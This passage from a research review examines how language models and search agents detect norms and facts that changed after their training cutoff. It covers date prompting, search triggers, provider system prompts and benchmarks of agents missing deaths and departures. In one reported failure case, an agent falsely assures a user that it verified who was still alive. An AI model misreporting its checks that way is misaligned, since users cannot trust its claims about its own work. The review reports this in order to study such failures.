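The expected-cost rule is less certain to catch it. With the figures in the table, the expected loss after one year is 0.49, just below the cost of a search, so the system would give the old term. About ten days later, it would search. Nobody knows the rate for such terms precisely enough to justify treating those two dates differently. If the developer takes the word "current" as a sign of change and doubles *r* to 0.1, the expected loss after one year is 0.95 and the system searches.

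Case B, the leaflet for families, has higher stakes because a mistake reaches many readers. If *L* is 50 instead of 10, the expected loss from the term alone is 2.4, almost five times the cost of a search. The professional body's notice is also easy to find, so *q* is close to 1. The difficulty is getting the system to recognise that the term matters. A classifier receives a request to write a leaflet, not a question whose answer changes, and Unified Active Retrieval might skip the search at its second step.

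One remedy would be to have the model write a draft, list the norms the draft relies on and estimate a rate for each. The combined risk can justify a search when no single norm does. Suppose a leaflet relies on eight norms, each with a rate of 0.01, and a mistake in any of them costs 10. After a year, the expected loss is about 0.10 for each norm separately. The chance that at least one has changed is

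$$1 - e^{-8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.077$$

which gives an expected loss of 0.77. A single search that covered all eight would be worth its cost of 0.5, but eight separate searches would not. No published test appears to have tried this with norms.

The formula fits poorly in case C, about photographs from a child's party, because it treats a change as a single event, whereas acceptance fell gradually from 60 to 40 percent. The value of *r* therefore depends on what the developer counts as a change. *q* is also low, because nobody announced the shift and a search may return old advice. If *q* is 0.3 and the other figures match the table, the rule doesn't trigger a search until more than three and a half years after the cutoff. The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the model's draft. If the draft already suggests asking the other parents first, *L* is close to zero and the system can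 reasonably skip the search.

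## Telling the model the date

The expected-cost rule depends on the time since a model's training cutoff, which the model can't work out unless its input includes today's date. Date-aware prompting supplies dates like this, but the name covers three different practices:

- **Stating today's date**, as in "Today is 5 December 2026."
- **Stating the training cutoff**, as in "Your training data end in January 2026."
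- **Naming the year a question is about**, as in "In France in 2020, what percentage of people agreed?"

Today's date and the cutoff together show how much time has passed since the model's training. For example, prompts in *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated documents, give December 2023 as the cutoff and 1 November 2024 as today's date, a gap of about ten months. With only today's date, a model has to guess its own cutoff, and some guess badly. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4 reported a cutoff of November 2023, a year before the one its developer declared, and that gpt-oss-120b reported September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff. Guessing too early a cutoff makes the gap look longer than it is, which would lead to needless searches rather than missed changes.

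Telling the model today's date could help by leading it to search or by changing the answer it gives without searching. The date can be a reason to suspect that a norm has changed, but it doesn't show whether, for example, a professional body has replaced a term. Without a search, the date can only bring out what the model has already learned. In an early test from *RealTime QA* (2022), GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions about recent news without searching. It got 39.7 percent right with the date in the prompt and 45.8 percent without it.

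### The date as a reason to search

In *RetrievalQA*, Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) tested whether telling models the date makes them search when they should. They collected 1,271 questions that GPT-4 couldn't answer unaided and asked five models whether each one required a search. Their method, TA-ARE (time-aware adaptive retrieval), adds today's date and four example questions to the prompt, two that need a search and two that don't. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model chose to search.

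| Model | Neither | Date only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 39.1 | 73.8 | 90.9 | 54.1 |
| Phi-2 | 94.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 47.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.3 | 36.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Average | 66.1 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |

The date alone raised the average by 5.9 points, but only because of TinyLlama, the smallest model. The average for the other four fell by 1.3 points, and GPT-3.5 searched less often when given the date. GPT-4 answered only 250 of the questions, so its gain of 2.4 points amounts to six questions. Adding the date to the examples raised the average by one point, but some models rose a lot and others fell a lot.

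Every question in the table needs a search, so a model that always searched would score 100. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues added 1,514 questions that GPT-2, a much weaker model, could answer from its stored knowledge. On the combined set, the date and the examples together raised the share of correct decisions by only 1.6 points on average. TinyLlama and Llama 2 made the right decision less than 45 percent of the time, although a model that never searched would have been right 54 percent of the time.

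These models are old, and newer ones may make better use of a date. But the reason for including it hardly applies to silent norm drift. Zhang and colleagues added the date because questions about new events often contain expressions such as "last week", and a request for a leaflet doesn't. Even in their test, only 242 of the 1,271 questions concerned recent news or fast-changing facts. Most of the others were about obscure subjects, for which the date is irrelevant. No newer study appears to have tested whether the date alone prompts a search, though AI agents have skipped necessary searches even when their instructions gave both today's date and the cutoff.

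An explicit instruction to search might make a date more useful. The system prompt of OpenAI's o4-mini, which *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* also reproduces, lists "cultural trends" among the topics that call for a search and requires one whenever the model is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is up to date. This trigger still depends on uncertainty, but about whether the knowledge is current. A model could be 97 percent sure that a term was standard at its cutoff and still doubt, given the cutoff and current dates, that it is standard now. Nobody appears to have tested whether models reason this way about norms.

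### Two senses of the current year

A model can repeat the date it is given without writing as if that date were current. van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year a model gives when asked with the year its verb tenses imply. They tested a small OLMo2 model with system prompts that named a current year, one for each year from 1900 to 2250. After extra training on such prompts, the model gave the right year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its tenses matched that year in only 1.7 percent and never implied a year outside 2019 to 2030.

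The year implied by a model's tenses comes from pretraining text, while its stated year depends largely on the examples in post-training. When the researchers moved every year in those examples 200 years ahead, the model's stated year became 2223, but its tenses still implied 2022. The researchers also found that the two senses of the year rely on different internal mechanisms.

Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both always stated the year given in the prompt. The larger model's tenses matched that year in 53.3 percent of cases, the best result of any model, while the smaller model's matched in only 1.1 percent.

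Most of the 351 years were far from the true date, whereas a real prompt usually has to move a model forward by only a year or two. The small OLMo2 model's tenses matched when the prompt named 2029, but they implied 2024 when it named 2041 and 2030 when it named 2058, so the match may have been luck. Verb tense is also not a norm, but models pick up both tense and the usual name for a disability as habits of wording in pretraining. A model could therefore state correctly that the year is 2026 and still use the vocabulary of 2022.

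A date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with each date in 2024, changing only the date. A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on mathematics. Two dates picked at random would usually differ by less. No date was consistently better than the others, and rewording the system prompt had an effect similar to changing the date. A developer who tests a dated prompt on a single day could easily mistake this noise for a benefit of telling the model the date.

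### Changes the model has already learned

Giving a date can work very well when the model has already learned the new answer. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed the correct form of every address. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned about the reform. Yet when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province at most 11 percent of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100 percent.

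This is close to a test of a written norm, since a law determines how people should write an address. A model that has learned both the old and new versions of a clinical guideline could have the same problem. Officials also settled the reform before it took effect. The National Assembly adopted the new provinces on 12 June, so a model with a cutoff later that month could have learned about them while the old ones were still in use.

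The position of the date matters too. In a follow-up test with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These two results differ in both reasoning and date position, but for most models a date in the question left fewer outdated answers than the same date in the system prompt. The researchers planned this comparison only after seeing their main results, and they ran each test once. If this result holds up, providers that automatically add today's date are putting it in the less effective place, because they add it to the system prompt.

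Phan and Nguyen also review tests on other kinds of fact. Hossain and colleagues found cases in which a model had learned the names of both an earlier and a later officeholder but gave the earlier one a higher probability. Adding a line with the date corrected 61 to 81 percent of these cases, depending on the model. Wallat and colleagues found mostly small gains from a line with both the date and the cutoff in a test on facts that changed in 2025.

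### Dated questions about attitudes

Most attitudes change gradually, and a model is unlikely to have learned an old and a new version of them. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested whether a date helps with this kind of change. They took 408 questions from two long-running international surveys, on topics such as religion, gender roles and trust, and paired each country's answers from an older year with its answers from a newer one. This gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, predicted the percentage of people who chose each answer, from a prompt that named the older year, the newer year or no year.

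The researchers measured errors with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of movement along the answer scale needed to turn one set of percentages into another. For *K* evenly spaced answers, the distance between distributions *p* and *q* is

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|$$

where *F*(*j*) is the share of people who chose answer *j* or an earlier one on the scale. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. The benefit of naming a year is the resulting fall in distance from the survey result, *G*:

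$$\text{benefit} = W(P_{\text{undated}}, G) - W(P_{\text{dated}}, G)$$

Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable to post photos from a child's party without asking the other parents. The figures below are invented.

| | Acceptable | Depends | Unacceptable | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey this year | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Prediction with no year | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
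| Prediction with this year | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 |

When no year is named, the prediction puts 60 percent of respondents on the first answer and 80 percent on the first two combined, compared with 40 and 60 percent in the survey. The two gaps of 0.20 add up to 0.40, and dividing by *K* − 1 = 2 gives a distance of 0.20. Naming the year halves the distance, so the benefit is 0.10. The benefit would be negative if naming the year made the prediction worse.

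The measure uses all the answers because the most common one can stay the same even when opinion changes a lot. In 1996, 70.1 percent of respondents in Bangladesh called army rule a very bad way to govern the country. By 2018, only 38.9 percent did, and the share who called it fairly or very good had risen from 6.8 to 39.0 percent. That is a distance of about 0.25, yet "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 percent of the pairs in which opinion shifted. A model that reports only the most common answer could therefore miss a large change in how many people disagree with it.

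Before comparing years, Saha and colleagues excluded the quarter of cases in which a model's undated prediction was furthest from every available survey. This made it less likely that a poor result was simply due to the model lacking information about the country.

Undated predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model, which is only slightly better than chance. When a question had two surveys, Llama 3.3's prediction was closer to the newer one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random choice. When a question had three or more, its prediction was closest to the newest 36.3 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 percent for a random choice.

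Naming a year did little to correct this. It improved 20 to 44 percent of the predictions, made 25 to 44 percent worse and left the rest unchanged, so the average benefit was about zero or slightly negative. For the largest shifts, those with a distance of at least 0.20 between the two surveys, naming the older year had an average benefit of 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models, but naming the newer year, as a system would to keep up with changing norms, had an average benefit between −0.005 and 0.003.

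The models had learned something about how attitudes change. For the largest shifts, a model's predictions usually moved in the right direction if they differed between the two years, but the typical predicted change was only 26 to 40 percent of the real one. When attitudes had barely moved, the models still predicted a noticeable change in 30 to 36 percent of cases.

Results also varied by topic and region. For large shifts in attitudes toward family life, the models' predictions moved in the right direction 94 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for democracy and social inequality. This is mildly encouraging for norms about manners and family life. In one of the two surveys, the models predicted both years accurately for 35 percent of large shifts in Western countries, but for only 16 percent in both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia.

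### How far undated answers lag behind

The same problem appears in newer models. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used ten measures from the World Values Survey to place 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values. They then asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to predict each country's answers, and placed the predictions on the same map. When the prompt gave no year, the predictions were closest to a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the newest one.

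This probably overstates the lag. A prediction can't be closest to a survey later than the newest one, so random errors can only make a model look out of date. Each country had three or four surveys, and picking one at random would give an average lag of 1 to 1.5 survey rounds. The models' average lags were 0.67 to 0.97 rounds, so their predictions leaned toward the newer surveys, though not strongly.

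Naming the year of the newest survey changed the average distance between the predictions and the survey results by less than 0.01 units on the map. The predictions were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the results. Daryani and colleagues point out that a question with no year already implies the present, so naming a recent year adds little. This may also be why naming the older year helped more than naming the newer one in ChronoCulture.

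Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) report a more favourable result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey and found that both models were closest to the newest round. But they averaged their results over countries, and included only countries whose opinions the models already matched well. Daryani and colleagues also found that the newest survey fit best on average, even though an earlier one fit better for many individual countries. The two studies are therefore compatible, but someone asking about one country can't rely on the average.

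ChronoCulture's surveys end in 2022 and those of Daryani and colleagues in 2023, so both studies mostly test changes that the models could have learned about in training. If naming a year does little to make the models' answers reflect those changes, it should do even less for changes after the cutoff, which the models could not have learned about in training. Both studies also measure personal attitudes, which can shift without a change in what people expect of one another.

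The contrast with the Vietnamese reform is probably due to the kind of change. A model can learn from a single news report that one province replaced another on 1 July 2025, but there is no such report for a gradual shift in attitudes. Much of the text that reflects the shift doesn't indicate when people held which view.

### Dates in the three cases

In case A, the question about a disability, the word "current" makes the date relevant, as "last week" does in a question about the news. With today's date and its cutoff date in its input, the model can work out that its knowledge is a year old, which is a good reason to search. If it answers without searching, it will give the old term, but it can add that this was the standard term as of its cutoff, so the user has a reason to check.

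The leaflet in case B has no word like "current", and today's date would normally be in the system prompt, where it seems to have less effect. Moving the date into the request wouldn't supply the new term, because that term wasn't in the model's training data. It could also do harm if the model printed today's date on the leaflet and made the old term look up to date. It would be safer for the software that runs the model to calculate the time since the cutoff and apply the expected-cost rule itself, so that the search doesn't depend on the model noticing that the date matters.

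In case C, about the party photographs, the training data contained no sign that acceptance would fall from 60 to 40 percent, so telling the model the current year would give it no reason to change its estimate of 60 percent. If opinion had already begun to fall before the cutoff, the model could extend the trend. But if it predicted 26 to 40 percent of the real change, as the models in ChronoCulture typically did for the largest shifts, it would lower its estimate by only 5 to 8 points and still conclude that most people find it acceptable to post the photographs without asking.

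## Search agents that decide for themselves what to check

In most current assistants, no separate rule or classifier controls when to search. The developer gives the model a search tool, and the model chooses whether to use it. A search agent is a language model that works this way and can search several times before it answers. The process is a loop:

1. **Offer.** The model's input includes a description of the search tool and the format for calling it.
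2. **Choice.** The model writes either an answer or a search query in that format.
3. **Search.** If the model wrote a query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
4. **Repeat.** The model chooses again, until it writes an answer.

The model makes the choice in the second step by predicting the next tokens, so the choice depends on the model's training and its input, including the developer's instructions. An agent can check a norm the user never mentioned, but only if its training or instructions lead it to.

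### Providers' guidance on when to search

According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, the model can search or not, depending on the prompt's content. OpenAI gives the example of a request for information from after the training cutoff, which typically leads to a search. Google describes a similar arrangement, in which a Gemini model judges whether Google Search can improve its response.

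According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, such as news, prices, or details about people, organisations and products that might have changed. It answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, for example when a user asks for established facts or creative writing.

None of these descriptions mentions advice, customs or norms. Anthropic's examples might even discourage a model from checking a norm, because "polycystic ovary syndrome" looks like an established fact and a request for a leaflet looks like a writing task. However, Anthropic notes that developers can use the system prompt to make Claude search more readily, so a company building a health assistant could list terminology and guidelines as reasons to search.

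The instructions in consumer apps are harder to examine. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions.

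Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a section on the training cutoff that uses current officeholders as its example. The section ends with a broader instruction, repeated in a newer Anthropic prompt, to direct the user to web search wherever Claude's knowledge could be superseded. This covers norms in principle, but the model still has to recognize that a particular norm could have changed. The Fable 5.1 prompt also covers legal advice, moral questions and accurate medical terminology, without telling Claude to check whether a law, an attitude or a term has changed.

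In the same prompt, Anthropic corrects one silent change by hand, telling Claude to direct people with eating disorders to one helpline instead of another that has been permanently disconnected. The correction is useful because a user who needs support wouldn't mention the disconnection, but this approach only works for changes that someone at the company has noticed.

*Claude Opus 4.7*, posted by the GitHub user elvec1o, contains an unofficial copy of an April 2026 prompt for chats with search turned on. In this copy, Claude must search before it answers any factual question about the present-day world, even when it is confident of the answer. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic had decided not to make these searches depend on the model's uncertainty. The prompt's examples include whether a law still applies, which is a question about a written norm. But a request for a leaflet isn't a factual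 question, so the instruction might not lead Claude to search for the right term.

The extracted prompt for o4-mini came closest to mentioning norms, listing "cultural trends" among the reasons to search. OpenAI shut that model down in October 2026.

### How training shapes the decision to search

Developers can train a search agent with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. The model learns a search policy, which determines when it searches based on its input.

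Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for any other, minus a small charge *c* for a search. If the model's stored answer matches with probability *p*, and its answer after a search matches with probability *q*, a search raises the expected reward when

$$q - c > p$$

The table applies this to questions about the standard terms for disabilities. The figures are invented: *q* = 0.98, *c* = 0.02, and 5 percent of the terms change in the year after the model's cutoff.

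| Reference answers | Expected reward without a search | Expected reward with a search |
|---|---|---|
| From the time of the cutoff | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| From a year later | 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92 | 0.96 |

Training with the older reference answers discourages the model from looking up these terms. Even without the penalty for searching, a search would gain only 0.01, which is a weak signal to learn from. The newer reference answers make training encourage these searches. The model still couldn't tell before searching which terms had changed, for the same reason as in the two-worlds example, but it would check them all.

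Newer answers are not enough if the training questions always state what to find. Questions like "What is the current term for this disability?" are easy to grade, while a request for a leaflet has no single reference answer. But a model trained only on such questions could learn to search for whatever the user asks about without learning to check the assumptions in its own draft. Phukan and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks for search agents, whose questions state what the agent has to find. They suggest training agents to choose what to verify, with an objective that balances accuracy against the cost of checking.

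### Questions that contain "currently"

A request for current information should be an easy case for a search agent. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested two small commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 288 questions with words such as "currently". Many were about leadership positions, and every answer had changed after February 2025, the later of the two models' cutoffs. Kale also checked that the new answer appeared in the first one or two Google results for a simple query. The models could search up to twice.

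GPT-5-mini searched for 87.5 percent of the questions and got 68.4 percent right. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 91.0 percent and got 60.8 percent right. Neither model got a question right without searching, so when they did search, they were right about 78 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. Most of the wrong answers came after a search, and Kale blames poorly worded queries.

The word "currently" may have had less influence than these search rates suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 still searched for about 78 percent of another set of 783 questions, which asked about fixed facts from before the cutoffs. The published counts for GPT-5-mini on that set conflict with its published accuracy, so they can't be used for the same comparison.

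Access to search also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. On the 783 older questions, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52 to 85 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41 to 75 percent. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident. Overconfidence can't explain all of GPT-5-mini's gap, because a model that is right 85 percent of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.15 on average. The rest must come from right answers given with low confidence, unless the published figures contain an error. Either way, confidence after a first search looks like a poor basis for deciding whether to run a second.

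Kale nevertheless recommends using low confidence to trigger the first search, because this beat a random choice on the 783 questions. But the answers to those questions can't go out of date, so the test provides no evidence about confident answers that have become outdated.

### Changes that the request doesn't mention

Phukan and colleagues tested the harder case, in which nothing in the request hints at a change. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the latest training cutoff reported for any model tested. For each event, they paired a direct request about the change with an indirect one that depends on the change without mentioning it.

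One pair of requests concerns Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died on 5 March 2026. The direct request asks whether Hoare is alive. The indirect request asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming language design. Another pair concerns Anne Hidalgo, who left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. The indirect request asks which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Hoare and Hidalgo would have been obvious suggestions before these events but are no longer valid.

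An agent could also leave out Hoare by chance, without having learned of the death. To reduce this problem, the researchers filtered the indirect requests separately for each model:

1. A language model wrote five indirect requests for each event.
2. The model under test answered each request three times with search turned off.
3. The researchers kept a request only if all three answers recommended the person.

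The filter removed most requests. With Claude Opus 4.7, for example, 935 of the 10,390 requests about deaths remained. For each model, the researchers sampled up to 200 of the remaining requests about deaths and 200 about departures, with no more than one per event. They then turned search on and counted an answer as right if it no longer recommended the person on the basis of the old fact. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with a human judge on at least 98.5 percent of those in a sample of indirect requests.

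The filter also makes the test a close match for silent norm drift. A model that recommends the same person three times out of three shows no doubt about that person, so a trigger based on agreement among answers would be unlikely to fire. The match isn't exact, because the rest of each list could vary and the researchers didn't measure confidence directly.

The researchers tested eight models released between February and May 2026. Six ran with their providers' own search tools, and all eight ran in a shared setup with the same search tool and system prompt. The prompt gave today's date and the model's training cutoff, and included an instruction to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. They ran the models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At low effort, most of the models did no such reasoning.

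The table gives the median fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct to indirect requests.

| Setup | Deaths, low effort | Deaths, high effort | Departures, low effort | Departures, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' own search tools | 40.5 | 27.5 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Shared setup | 42.5 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The agents rarely failed because they couldn't find the change. At high effort, they answered at least 96.5 percent of direct questions about deaths correctly in every case except MiMo-V2.5-Pro with its provider's own tool, which scored 86.0 percent. Direct accuracy was lower than indirect accuracy only for Qwen3.7-Max at low effort with its provider's tool, which got 21 percent of the direct questions about deaths right.

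The next table gives each model's percentage of right answers on deaths in the shared setup. Each model had its own filtered set of requests, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, low effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 26.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 |
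| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 31.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100.0 | no result | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 86.5 |

Every event came after the model's cutoff, so the instruction to search applied to every request. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search for 68 percent of the indirect requests about deaths at low effort and 23 percent at high effort. When it ran at least two searches, it was right nearly 80 percent of the time at either effort level, close to the other models' accuracy. The researchers didn't run the shared setup without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown, but it doesn't ensure that a model searches.

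The results may not match what people see in the Claude app. Anthropic notes that its consumer prompts don't apply to its interface for developers. The researchers probably used that interface, in which case Claude Opus 4.7 didn't get the consumer prompt's instruction that being confident doesn't justify skipping a search. However, the shared setup included a similar instruction, which often failed.

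The filter may also make the indirect scores slightly too high. A model that recommends someone 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of passing the filter (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and it would then leave the person out of a fifth of its answers by chance. The benchmark also contains only facts that have changed, so an agent that checked everything would lose no points for needless searches.

### Four ways to miss a change

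Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures on indirect requests in the shared setup into four types:

- **Reasoning error.** The agent finds the change but ignores it. GLM-5.1 retrieved a news report on the death of the American football player Craig Morton and still recommended Morton to help run a museum exhibit.
- **Ineffective explicit search.** The agent asks the right question but doesn't find the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" and found reports of the car-parts maker's 104th birthday. Iskenderian had died in February 2026, but the agent assured the user that it had verified who was still alive.
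- **Indirect search.** The agent runs a search that could have revealed the change by luck. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked whether the film director Alexander Kluge was still active in television, and found older pages about Kluge's production company.
- **No search or an unrelated one.** Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes and recommended commissioning a new one, without checking whether the painter was alive.

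DeepSeek-V4-Pro put 2025 in its search query even though its prompt gave the test date, which was in 2026. This resembles van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a model can repeat the current year correctly while writing as if it were still an earlier one. A single query is weak evidence, but it suggests that software should check the year in an agent's queries.

In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75 percent of failures on deaths involved no search or an unrelated one. Failures on departures were more evenly mixed, with a median of 50 percent involving no search, an unrelated search or an indirect one. A human check matched the sorting for 98 percent of the sampled failures on deaths and 81 percent on departures. The largest group of disagreements on departures, 14 of 31, was about whether a search was indirect or unrelated, so the combined figure is more reliable than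 the separate figure for either type.

More reasoning helped mainly because it led the agents to search for the change. For deaths, high effort reduced failures in which the agent made no relevant search by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points, across the seven models with results at both effort levels. For departures, the figures were 9.1 and 9.4 points. The other types of failure barely changed.

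GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 35.5 to 94.5 percent on deaths. On requests shared by five of the models, it ran no search for 58.5 percent at low effort but only 2.5 percent at high effort, when it typically made 16 queries per request. Kimi K2.6 stayed at 78.5 percent because it already searched for most requests at low effort.

GPT-5.4 had the same weights and training cutoff at both levels, so a model can become much better at identifying what to check without any newer knowledge. The improvement requires more computation for every request, including the many in which nothing has changed.

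### Why agents check officeholders more than deaths

Accuracy fell more for deaths than for departures in 23 of 27 combinations of model, setup and effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely. If so, the agents have learned from their training data a rough rule for searching when a fact is of a kind that changes often.

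That trigger seems to depend on the kind of fact, not the particular person. Hockney was in his late eighties and Iskenderian was 104. A man in his late eighties has a more than one in ten chance of dying within a year, at least double the rate that the expected-cost example used for norms. An agent applying the expected-cost rule would often have checked such people, but these agents mostly didn't.

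A change in the established term for a disability is probably more like a death than a departure from office. It is rare, no election serves as a reminder, and it makes every leaflet with the old term outdated. Phukan and colleagues conclude that agents should consider both how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it.

They also suggest that newer training data could help even when it doesn't include the change. A model that has learned about an upcoming election may be more inclined to check who won, and one that has learned that a professional body plans to review a term could be more inclined to look up the result.

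### From people to norms

Neither study included a norm, so any conclusion about norms is an inference. The indirect requests in Phukan and colleagues' benchmark ask for advice, but the advice is wrong because a fact about a person has changed.

The inference is most secure for changes by decree, because these have a date, a public notice and an old answer that a grader can recognise. A benchmark for such norms could use the same method. Researchers would collect terms and rules that professional bodies replaced after a model's cutoff, write a direct and an indirect request for each, and keep the indirect requests for which the model used the old norm in all three answers it gave without search. They should also include unchanged norms to measure needless searches.

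Some related findings suggest that search agents would have at least as much difficulty with norms as with people, because a norm is often a requirement that the user leaves unstated. Phukan and colleagues review three benchmarks in which success depends on something unstated, such as a limited number of seats. Agents rarely looked for the missing information, even when one tool call would have revealed it.

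Norms can also depend on details that the user left out. In another benchmark the paper reviews, agents that searched harder instead of resolving an ambiguous request sometimes did worse than if they had guessed. If a leaflet's wording depends on the country, the agent may need to ask the user which country it is for before searching.

A model that finds the notice of a changed norm may still give the outdated answer. According to Phukan and colleagues, earlier research found that models are more likely to keep an outdated stored answer if it also appears in the documents they retrieve. The old term in a notice makes it easy to find, but may also make the model more likely to keep using that term.

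In **case A**, the user directly asks for the current term for a disability. The frontier models scored high on direct questions, which suggests that they would usually find the new term. But "Is Tony Hoare alive?" specifies the exact fact to check, while "What is the current term?" is open-ended, like many of Kale's questions. The two smaller models got only 61 and 68 percent of those right. An agent will therefore probably search in case A, but its answer may be wrong.

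**Case B** is an indirect request. An agent that writes the leaflet might search for symptoms, treatments and support groups, using the old term in each query. Six months after the notice, many of the pages it finds would still use the old term, which could make the term look current. Similarly, the search for Hockney's landscapes returned pages about the paintings and nothing about his death. One query about the term itself would find the notice, but the agent would have to decide to run it.

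An agent may find it harder to spot what needs checking in the leaflet than in the recommendations. The recommended people are the substance of the answer, so an agent that reviews its list has an obvious set of names to check. In the leaflet, the term is part of the wording of almost every sentence, and the agent may not treat it as a claim. But a search about the disability might turn up the notice by chance, since the notice and the leaflet share a subject. We would need a test to find out which effect is larger.

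**Case C**, about the party photographs, has no simple fact to check, such as whether someone is alive. An agent could search for current views on posting pictures of other people's children, but no single page could confirm what parents now expect of one another. The benchmark's scoring method wouldn't work here either, because it checks whether an outdated name is missing from the answer, and both good and bad advice about the photographs can be worded in many ways.

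## Retrieving for every question

A search agent often misses a change because it never searches for one. Retrieving for every question means the agent doesn't have to decide whether to search. The two-worlds argument also doesn't apply to this approach, because it covers only signals computed before retrieval.

Something still has to determine what to search for. Always-on retrieval catches a changed norm only if it meets three conditions:

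1. **Query.** The search terms reach the topic of the norm.
2. **Document.** A document that reports or reflects the change exists, and it ranks high enough for the system to fetch it.
3. **Use.** The model follows that document instead of its stored knowledge or an older page.

The chance of catching the change is the product of the probabilities of the three conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold. The figures below are invented.

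| Case | Query | Document | Use | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for the current term | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| B: asks for a leaflet | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| C: asks about party photographs | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Case B fails at the query stage because the system searches for the leaflet's subject but not for the term itself. If those searches return the same pages whether or not the term has changed, the leaflet will use the same term either way. A perfect search engine would raise the chance of catching the change only from 17 to 19 percent, while queries that reached the term 90 percent of the time would raise it to 79 percent. Case C fails mainly at the document stage, because nobody announced that opinion had shifted.

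### Old years and old assumptions in queries

Some systems search on the user's own words, and others have a model write the query. *How Claude Code Search Actually Works* (2026), an account based on leaked source code, describes how Anthropic's coding agent does the latter. The software doesn't split a complex question into several searches. Its only built-in guidance on wording is the current month and year, with an instruction to use the current year when searching for recent information.

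Other developers and users have run into the problem this guidance addresses. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (May 2025), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its searches, and that stating the date seemed to help. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* describes a fault in chat-ui, software for chat interfaces. An instruction about past events included the words "not today's year", which led models to avoid the current year altogether and fill in the search tool's date limits with old dates from their training data.

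These reports don't show how common the problem is. The second kind of mistake is worse because an old end date completely excludes the notice of a new term, whereas an old year in a query may lower its ranking. Software can prevent both mistakes by filling in the dates itself.

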